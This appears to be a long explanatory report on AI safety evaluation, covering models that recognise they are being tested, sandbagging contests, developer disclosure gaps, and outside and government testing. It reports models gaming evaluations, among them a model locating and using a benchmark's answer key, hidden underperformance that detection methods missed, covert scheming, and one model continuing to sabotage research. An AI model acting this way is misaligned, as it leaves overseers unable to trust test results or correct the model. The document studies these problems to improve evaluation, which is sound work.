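Evaluators should compare each update with the last version that had a full evaluation, not just with the previous update. If they compare it only with the previous update and investigate when a score rises by at least five points, ten updates that add three points each would raise the score by 30 points without triggering an investigation. If they also compare each update with the last fully evaluated version, the second update would trigger an investigation because its score would be six points higher.

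## What if the model recognises the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, worse, or the same. This weakens some findings more than others. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But good behaviour, even in a hundred tests that the model recognised, is much weaker evidence of how it will behave when it takes the situation to be real.

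### How a model can tell

Evaluators usually don't tell a model that it is being tested, because that would make the test less like ordinary use, which is what they want to observe. Unlike the psychiatrist who examined Ernest Smith, they have no legal duty to give a warning.

A model can often tell that it is being tested. It may recognise a well-known benchmark from its training data, or infer from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely more on context and less on the format of the question.

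*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. The questions were oddly specific and combined many conditions, so the model guessed that they came from a benchmark and that it was BrowseComp. It then found the answer key and used it. Nobody had told the model about the test, and it did this using the research skill that the test was meant to measure.

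The setting can also make a model suspect a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave models that control robots harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hidden hazard. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met the hazard straight away.

### Stated and unstated recognition

Recognition is stated when a model writes that it may be in a test, usually in its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. It is unstated when the model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use but the model writes nothing about it. In either case, a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

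| What evaluators measure | How they measure it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to recognise tests | Ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test | The question may suggest the answer |
| Stated recognition | Read the model's reasoning and answers | The model may not write down what it has recognised |
| Unstated recognition | Examine the model's internal activity | Evaluators need special access, and the signal may reflect something else |
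| Change in behaviour | Compare the same task in a test-like and an ordinary form | The two forms may differ in other ways |

How often models say they recognise a test varies widely between models and tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, and treats such figures as lower bounds.

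In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied unstated recognition in six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from a study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two prompts to get a direction, then measured how far new prompts lay along it. In every model, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

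At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model recognised a test. The internal signal failed to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never reached 0.19, and for most models it was no better than a random direction would give. Pushing the internal activity towards the "evaluation" side made models mention tests more often, so the direction has something to do with recognition. But the signal may partly reflect differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and real conversations.

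Anthropic used a different method, a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into text. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that it found signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%, which suggests that the method detects something specific to tests. But Anthropic did not measure whether behaviour also changed. The 26% is also not comparable with the 9% for stated recognition, because the tests were different.

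An experiment by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, shows why evaluators can't rely on a model's reasoning alone to reveal that it has recognised a test. The researchers trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests. Their main model still used type hints seven percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller one 65 points more often. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them. It doesn't show how often this happens naturally, because the researchers trained the behaviour into the models.

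### Can models tell when someone asks them?

EvalDetectBench measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need or to measure the model's performance. Because a question that works well for one model may work badly for another, they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

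All 12 models did much better than guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. This means Opus 4.6 would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. The newest model in each closed-model family did best.

On some of the benchmarks, three leading models labelled the transcripts as tests more than 83% of the time on average. That figure overstates how well they could tell tests from ordinary use, because models often called real conversations tests too. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, about half of all verdicts were "test".

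The researchers also found that the scores depended partly on which model had written the replies in a real conversation. All the judges rated Claude's replies as more natural than those of GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in the scores, when it should have explained none, and this could change the ranking of the models. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction.

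The researchers regard their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which the researchers did not check. The real conversations they used also came from public sources and may differ from what any one developer's users send.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

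The most direct evidence comes from a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. OpenAI had trained models not to scheme, which roughly means not to pursue aims they hide from the people they work for. Afterwards, the models took fewer covert actions in tests but reasoned more about whether they were being tested. The improvement could therefore have come from better behaviour in general or from being better at recognising tests.

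To find out, the researchers altered the models' reasoning about being tested. Covert actions became more common when they suppressed this reasoning and less common when they inserted it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that recognising the test caused at least part of the measured improvement. This doesn't show how the models behave in real use, because a test differs from real use in other ways even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

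Researchers have also steered models' internal activity to change how readily the models recognise tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that steering may also weaken whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests. The model would then misbehave more even if recognising the tests had no effect on its behaviour, so more misbehaviour after steering doesn't show that the model had been behaving well because it recognised them.

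Other experiments have found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of open-weight models, inserting and removing statements about being tested, and that the answers changed only slightly, if at all. Perhaps those models' answers were already fixed before the reasoning mentioned the test.

The effect may also depend on what kind of test the model suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. The researchers then inserted one idea or the other into reasoning that had mentioned no test, and 10 of the 11 insertions shifted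 compliance in the predicted direction. The average effect across both kinds of suspicion could be close to zero even though each has a large effect.

The SayDo results are harder to interpret. Alt gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks, in settings that ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. In one task, the models were told to mix two stock bottles that turned out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it showed no suspicion. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

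Alt nevertheless found that suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably meant to pour the chemicals, and poured them.

The comparison can't show what effect suspicion has, because Alt did not control which episodes made the model suspicious. A model that reasons more carefully may be more likely both to notice the hazard and to suspect a test. The setting may also explain part of the gap. Across the models, suspicion was more common when the model gave a single answer than when it controlled the robot step by step (19% against 6%), and unsafe actions were less common (21% against 43%). Combining the two settings would produce a gap even if suspicion made no difference.

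Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it realises that a simulation has no real consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour in tests occurs because the model thinks researchers want to see it. Evaluators therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that a model always behaves worse in real use than in a test.

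### Which findings survive?

Recognition affects propensity tests most, since they measure what a model chooses to do, and recognising the test may change that choice. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, where the developer's limit is 10%. If recognition has lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, the model will scheme in 25% of similar situations in real use. The developer would conclude that the model is within the limit when it is far above it.

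Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. One model might always be safe in tests it recognises and never safe in ordinary use, while another is safe half the time in both. Across an equal mixture of the two conditions, both models would average 50%, however many runs the evaluators made. Evaluators could tell the models apart only by comparing results between the two conditions.

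Capability tests are less vulnerable because one genuine success proves the ability even if the model recognised the test. Recognition can inflate a score, as it did when Opus 4.6 found the answer key to BrowseComp, but evaluators can look for cheating in the transcripts. A low score is harder to check because the model may have failed on purpose.

| Finding | Effect of recognition |
| --- | --- |
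| The model completed the attack | Stands if the success was genuine |
| The model failed to complete the attack | Weaker, because the model may have held back |
| The model misbehaves in 5% of cases | Holds for the test, but the rate in real use could be higher or lower |
| The model misbehaves less often than the limit allows | Could be the opposite of the truth |

Evaluators have responded to this problem in different ways. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. The UK AI Security Institute instead published its findings with a warning. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which four Claude models worked as research assistants inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research unprompted. But all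 four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, so the institute could not rule out that recognising the test had affected the result.

The institute also gave the models research that an earlier model had already started to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Recognition matters less for Mythos Preview's result, because the model sabotaged the research even though it could have identified the test. But it may have continued only because it thought the scenario was fictional, so the 7% is still a poor estimate of what it would do in a real company. Opus 4.7's result is less informative, because the model may have avoided sabotage only because it recognised the test.

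### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging threatens capability testing in particular, because a developer may conclude that a model needs few safeguards when the model has hidden what it can do.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes strategically underperform, or "sandbag", when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues reported strategic underperformance that nobody had directly requested, but in scenarios designed to bring out scheming. Neither result rules out sandbagging by newer models, and successful sandbagging would be hard to detect.

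A model can also underperform without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer might train a model to stop refusing requests and accidentally teach it to give poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, held a contest to test how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five versions of an open model, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It did not train the other three to sandbag, but it gave some of the models strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

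In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It then found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

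Flipping a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. With just five models and one blue team, the contest can't measure how accurate these methods are, but it gives no reason to trust them. Internal activity correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the odd habits caused false alarms in other models, and the blue team found the results hard to interpret.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on one correct answer from the test in question, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. But some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training on other tests didn't work.

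This is fairly good news for capability evaluations, because evaluators mainly need to know what the model can do, not why it did badly before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test to remove possible sandbagging. They caution that a model with a simple password lock may be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own aims. The method also needs at least one correct answer to train on.

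Forensic neuropsychologists use another method to catch people who fake a disability. Someone who can't answer a set of four-option questions will get about 25% right by guessing. Anyone who scores far lower must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions, a guesser has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting ten or fewer right.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers, so their scores did not fall below chance and the method missed them. It would also miss a more capable model that scored 60% by imitating an average student. In the contest, imitating a real but weaker model was similarly effective against investigators who could only read transcripts and try prompts.

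### Does repetition make recognition more likely?

Repeated runs don't make a model more likely to recognise a test if each run starts afresh, since the model has no memory of earlier ones. The risk comes from using the same tests for months or years, because contamination can help later models recognise a test as well as answer it. Even new questions can be recognisable if they follow a familiar pattern.

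If evaluators vary the tests, repetition can instead help reveal the effect of recognition. They can give a model the same task in a test-like form and in a form that resembles ordinary use, then compare the results. If the gap were as large as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, 24% against 39%, they would need about 150 independent runs of each form to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and with ten runs of each they would usually miss it.

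A gap doesn't prove that recognition caused it, because rewording a task can also make it easier or clearer. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest removing suspicious features one at a time to see which matter. They also advise checking that the scoring rule treats both forms alike, and trying several versions of ordinary use. If the behaviour barely changes across many versions, evaluators can be more confident in the result, though the model might still have recognised every version as a test.

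### What can evaluators do about it?

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Alt placed one or two routine jobs before each hazardous task, so that the hazard came up during ordinary work. Even so, the models' reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of single-answer episodes.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition in open-weight models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A convincing imitation of a company's email system is little use if the email contains a request nobody would make. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated recognition, even in capable models. Such instructions are easy to remove, but if a product uses them, a test without them is less like real use.

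A more realistic test can also be less safe. In the AI Security Institute's August incident, agents with internet access acted against real people. Evaluators have to simulate the dangerous parts, and a capable model may notice where the simulation is unrealistic.

Another remedy is to build tests from real use. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI in which evaluators take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. The user's messages are then genuine, but the earlier replies usually come from a different model, and their style still affects whether the new model takes the conversation for a test. This effect remained when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested, which an outside evaluator may not be able to get.

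Ordinary conversations are also unlikely to include the rare situations that matter most for severe harm. An evaluator might search a million of them without finding one in which a model has both a reason and an opportunity to sabotage its developer's research. Tests drawn from real use are therefore better for finding common failures than rare ones.

Studying a model's internal activity could help where realistic tests don't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave in a test as it did with real users. They could check this because they knew how they had trained the model. With an ordinary frontier model, evaluators don't know the correct result, so they can't easily tell whether they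 have removed the model's suspicion that it is being tested or damaged its safety training.

Outside evaluators often lack the access to do this kind of work. Developers have the access, but if they train a model until it stops stating that it recognises a test, it may learn to hide its recognition while still acting on it. The test then becomes less informative, because evaluators lose a warning that the result may be too favourable. Bharadwaj describes a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK institute in which newer open-weight models stated their recognition more often than older ones, which made them look safer in tests.

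## Who checks the evaluator, and who answers for the model?

Outside testers and governments check some of what developers report about their models, but they usually need the developers' cooperation. Nobody has the job of arguing for the model, so people with interests of their own have to catch an evaluator's mistakes.

### What each assessor stands to gain

Developers have the most obvious motive for bias, because a reassuring result lets them release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. They also decide which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a speech in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, warned that evaluations can be biased when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

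Two documented errors in Anthropic's work favoured the company, although a motive is not evidence of bias. In the first, METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer in its staff survey as a no. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the second. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its models' chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

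Neither error shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Both became known because Anthropic allowed an outside review, so a company with no known errors may never have had such a review.

Outside testers depend on developers for access and sometimes for income. METR has been unusually open about this. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected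 such choices, but stood by its conclusions.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models privately for developers and also publishes its own results. When it launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) said it paid for the public tests itself, kept full editorial control and had a published conflict-of-interest policy. But it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which supplies chips to AI developers. It reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). That finding isn't evidence of favouritism, and other researchers can examine the results Gray Swan publishes.

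Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments. A tester would then depend less on any one company, though it would still depend on the industry. Donations, the main alternative so far, are unpredictable.

Groups that work on AI safety may have the opposite motive, since an alarming finding can bring attention and donations. METR's reviews don't fit this suspicion well. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But one organisation's reviews are weak evidence of how other groups behave.

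### What developers leave out

For most readers, a developer's own report is the main evidence about a new model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how much three reports from spring 2025 disclosed about chemical and biological tests in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know, such as the exact model version, the grading method and the result that would rule out a capability.

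Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

Disclosure also varied within and between reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

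The researchers picked some of the most detailed reports available, so the industry as a whole was probably less open. But the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. McCaslin had also helped write the standard, and scoring involved some subjective judgement. The researchers tried to limit this by having two people score most tests independently and by inviting the companies to object.

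Missing details can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the company's earlier models, and it appeared somewhat better than them. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. The comparison unfairly favored the model on one test, because the experts had taken a harder version.

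An omission doesn't prove that a developer had something to hide. AISI notes that Canada's AI safety institute accepts withholding sensitive details because they could help attackers or contaminate future tests. STREAM also lets a developer that withholds details for security reasons meet the criterion by having an outsider confirm them. Even so, Anthropic could probably have published one question, redacted if necessary, from its private 33-question test on biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

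These figures are too old to show how developers report today. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a wider audit of evaluation reporting. It also proposes combining developers' reports, test-run data and benchmark descriptions so that people can monitor reporting continuously.

### What outside testers need

An outside tester needs access to the model, information about it, enough time, and freedom to publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed the first three and proposed three levels of access:

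| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it may be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Basic facts, such as the model's tools and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal activity and train the model further on their own data | Details such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A large increase in capability |
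| AL3 | Also examine the model's internals fully and control how further training works | Much fuller records, such as complete internal reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Many of the methods researchers use to find hidden abilities, such as further training, require more access than AL1 gives. Testers who can only send prompts may therefore report that a model lacks an ability that the developer could have found.

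Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks. Testers could work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to each token, and a malicious tester could misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can usually manage these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers or by having testers work on site.

Time is often the most obvious shortage. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't build new tests or repeat ones that failed. Even 20 business days is only half the length of the laboratory trial with novices. But in 20 days the developer may also change the model so much that the result no longer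 applies to the version it releases.

The EU Code says developers who sign it should give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes", but doesn't specify what these mean for access to a model. Charnock and colleagues interpret the three standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They also discuss AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. AEF-1 requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test but, like the Code, doesn't specify which kinds of access each case requires.

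At least one evaluator has gained more freedom to publish. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so it sent its 2025 review to Anthropic for approval before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. In the 2026 exercise with four companies, METR's agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, although they could still redact or anonymise their private information. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it.

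### Government testing in autumn 2026

Governments don't usually sell frontier models, but they want their own countries to benefit from them, and they can keep findings secret. The US government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, reports that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped releasing reports on the safety of particular systems.

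Two former officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear the government could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think working more closely with the president's office could bring CAISSI more influence and money. The reported request makes interference easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding.

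CAISSI continues to produce guidance and tests. It helped write the October practices for handling AI incidents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. It also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. Scale AI keeps the test data private to prevent contamination, but this makes it harder for outsiders to look for faulty questions.

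The White House has been secretive about its testing plans. In August it finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability, but an official didn't immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to CNA's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the framework was still not public. An executive order also provides for the US government to see some models before anyone else outside the companies that develop them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a classified threshold determines which models the government sees early, so the public can't check whether the government applies it consistently.

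Britain's AISI publishes more, but it depends on foreign companies for models and has no legal power to demand them. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had given comparable US organisations access and did not publicly explain its decision. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

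Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the change as a reversal of US policy. The Indian Express reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

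A tester that companies can shut out has a reason to avoid offending them. AISI has still published unwelcome findings, including its August report on the unauthorised actions of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The British government is less open about which models AISI tests. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when Narayan was asked in January whether AISI had received particular models before release, he replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether it found nothing, chose not to publish, or never had access.

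### Who pays for a false positive?

A defendant's lawyer protects the client and tests the prosecution's evidence. People disagree about whether an AI model has any interests to protect, but someone still needs to test the evidence against it, because a wrong finding can harm people.

If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model is dangerous, its developer loses sales and spends money on unnecessary safeguards. The developer can argue its own case, but customers and security teams who lose access to the model usually have no part in the assessment. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that in two British government pilots, frontier AI helped identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. A false positive that kept such models from the government could have left some of those vulnerabilities in place for longer.

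The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 show how widely a false positive could affect users. According to TNW, the US government cut off foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. One reason for the restrictions, according to RUSI, was a disagreement over a possible way around the model's safeguards. The disagreement doesn't show that the finding was a false positive, but if it was, people outside the United States lost access partly because of an error.

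Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a correct warning later. A developer that trains a model to correct a fault the model doesn't have could introduce a new one.

A developer often defends its model because a finding of danger hurts its business, but it can also have a reason to blame the model. After an accident in testing, a company may prefer to discuss the model's behaviour rather than its own badly configured test environment. In its August incident report, AISI disclosed the misleading instructions it had given some agents. Omitting them would have hidden a problem with the test and made the model look worse.

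### Checks that can replace some of an advocate's work

An advocate would first ask evaluators to release transcripts, so that other people can see whether a success was genuine and whether a failure came from a lack of ability or a broken tool. Some transcripts contain hazardous information, but evaluators can redact them or show them only to trusted reviewers. Transcripts are less useful for finding a method the evaluators never tried, and they may not show whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

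Evaluators can also publish the weaknesses of their own test. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI devoted much of its report to caveats. The models ran without safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. A router fault also let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines meant to block its way. Critics could have used any of these facts to dispute the result, but only AISI could have known about all of them.

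A second team checking an evaluation needs to question the test's design as well as repeat the runs, and the developer has to keep the same version of the model available. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that did not show up in OpenAI's version. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored the advice. If SecureBio had copied OpenAI's method exactly, it would probably have found the same tie.

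A developer can assign someone to dispute its finding. Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR identifies the internal reviewers as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. They know the company's methods well, but they also work for it. They examined a claim that the risk was very low. A finding that a model is dangerous needs a similar reviewer, told to look for innocent explanations such as a misleading prompt or a grading error.

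METR provided the outside review of that report. In August 2025, Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft and asked for comments on the argument and the planned redactions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. It then asked for more evidence on five subjects, such as the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring.

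Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so any dangerous aims would probably have shown up. METR's main objection was that recognising a test, or leaving out a suspicious thought, might be simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down. METR concluded that Anthropic had too much confidence in its alignment tests, but still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

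The exchange improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor, some of them new. But METR could check the argument more thoroughly than the facts behind it. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one when it finished the review.

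For a later review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February report and the revised March version, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed.

### Asking the model

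Evaluators can ask a model to comment on its own assessment. AISI did something similar in its study of research sabotage, when it asked four Claude models to distinguish its scenarios from real use. AISI knew the right answers, so it could check the models' answers.

A model's comment about an evaluation is most useful when evaluators can check it. If the model reports that a tool crashed or that the grader rejected a correct answer, evaluators can look at the logs, so the model's motive for mentioning the fault doesn't matter.

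A model's claim that it has good intentions is worth much less, because a deceptive model would probably make the same claim. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. If 99% of honest models and 95% of scheming ones would deny it, a denial lowers that chance only to about 9.6%:

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) = about 0.096.

On the same assumptions, an admission would raise the chance that the model is scheming to about 36%. That would justify further investigation but would be weak grounds for a finding, because most models that admitted to scheming would not be scheming. A leading question could make false admissions more common, so evaluators should word the question neutrally and ask it in several fresh sessions.

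There is also an ethical argument for asking a model for its objections. People who think models may be owed consideration can argue that nobody knows for certain whether models have experiences or interests, and that hearing their objections takes little effort. Those who regard models only as objects of testing can reply that the objections are products of training, and that treating a model as a party to the assessment distracts from the people the model might harm.

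Both can support accurate records and independent review, since people benefit from these whether or not the model does. They are more likely to disagree about whether to warn a model before a test. A warning would treat the model more like a person taking an exam, but it could change the result. Asking the model for comments afterwards avoids that problem, as long as the developer keeps the exchange out of later models' training data, where it could help them recognise the test.
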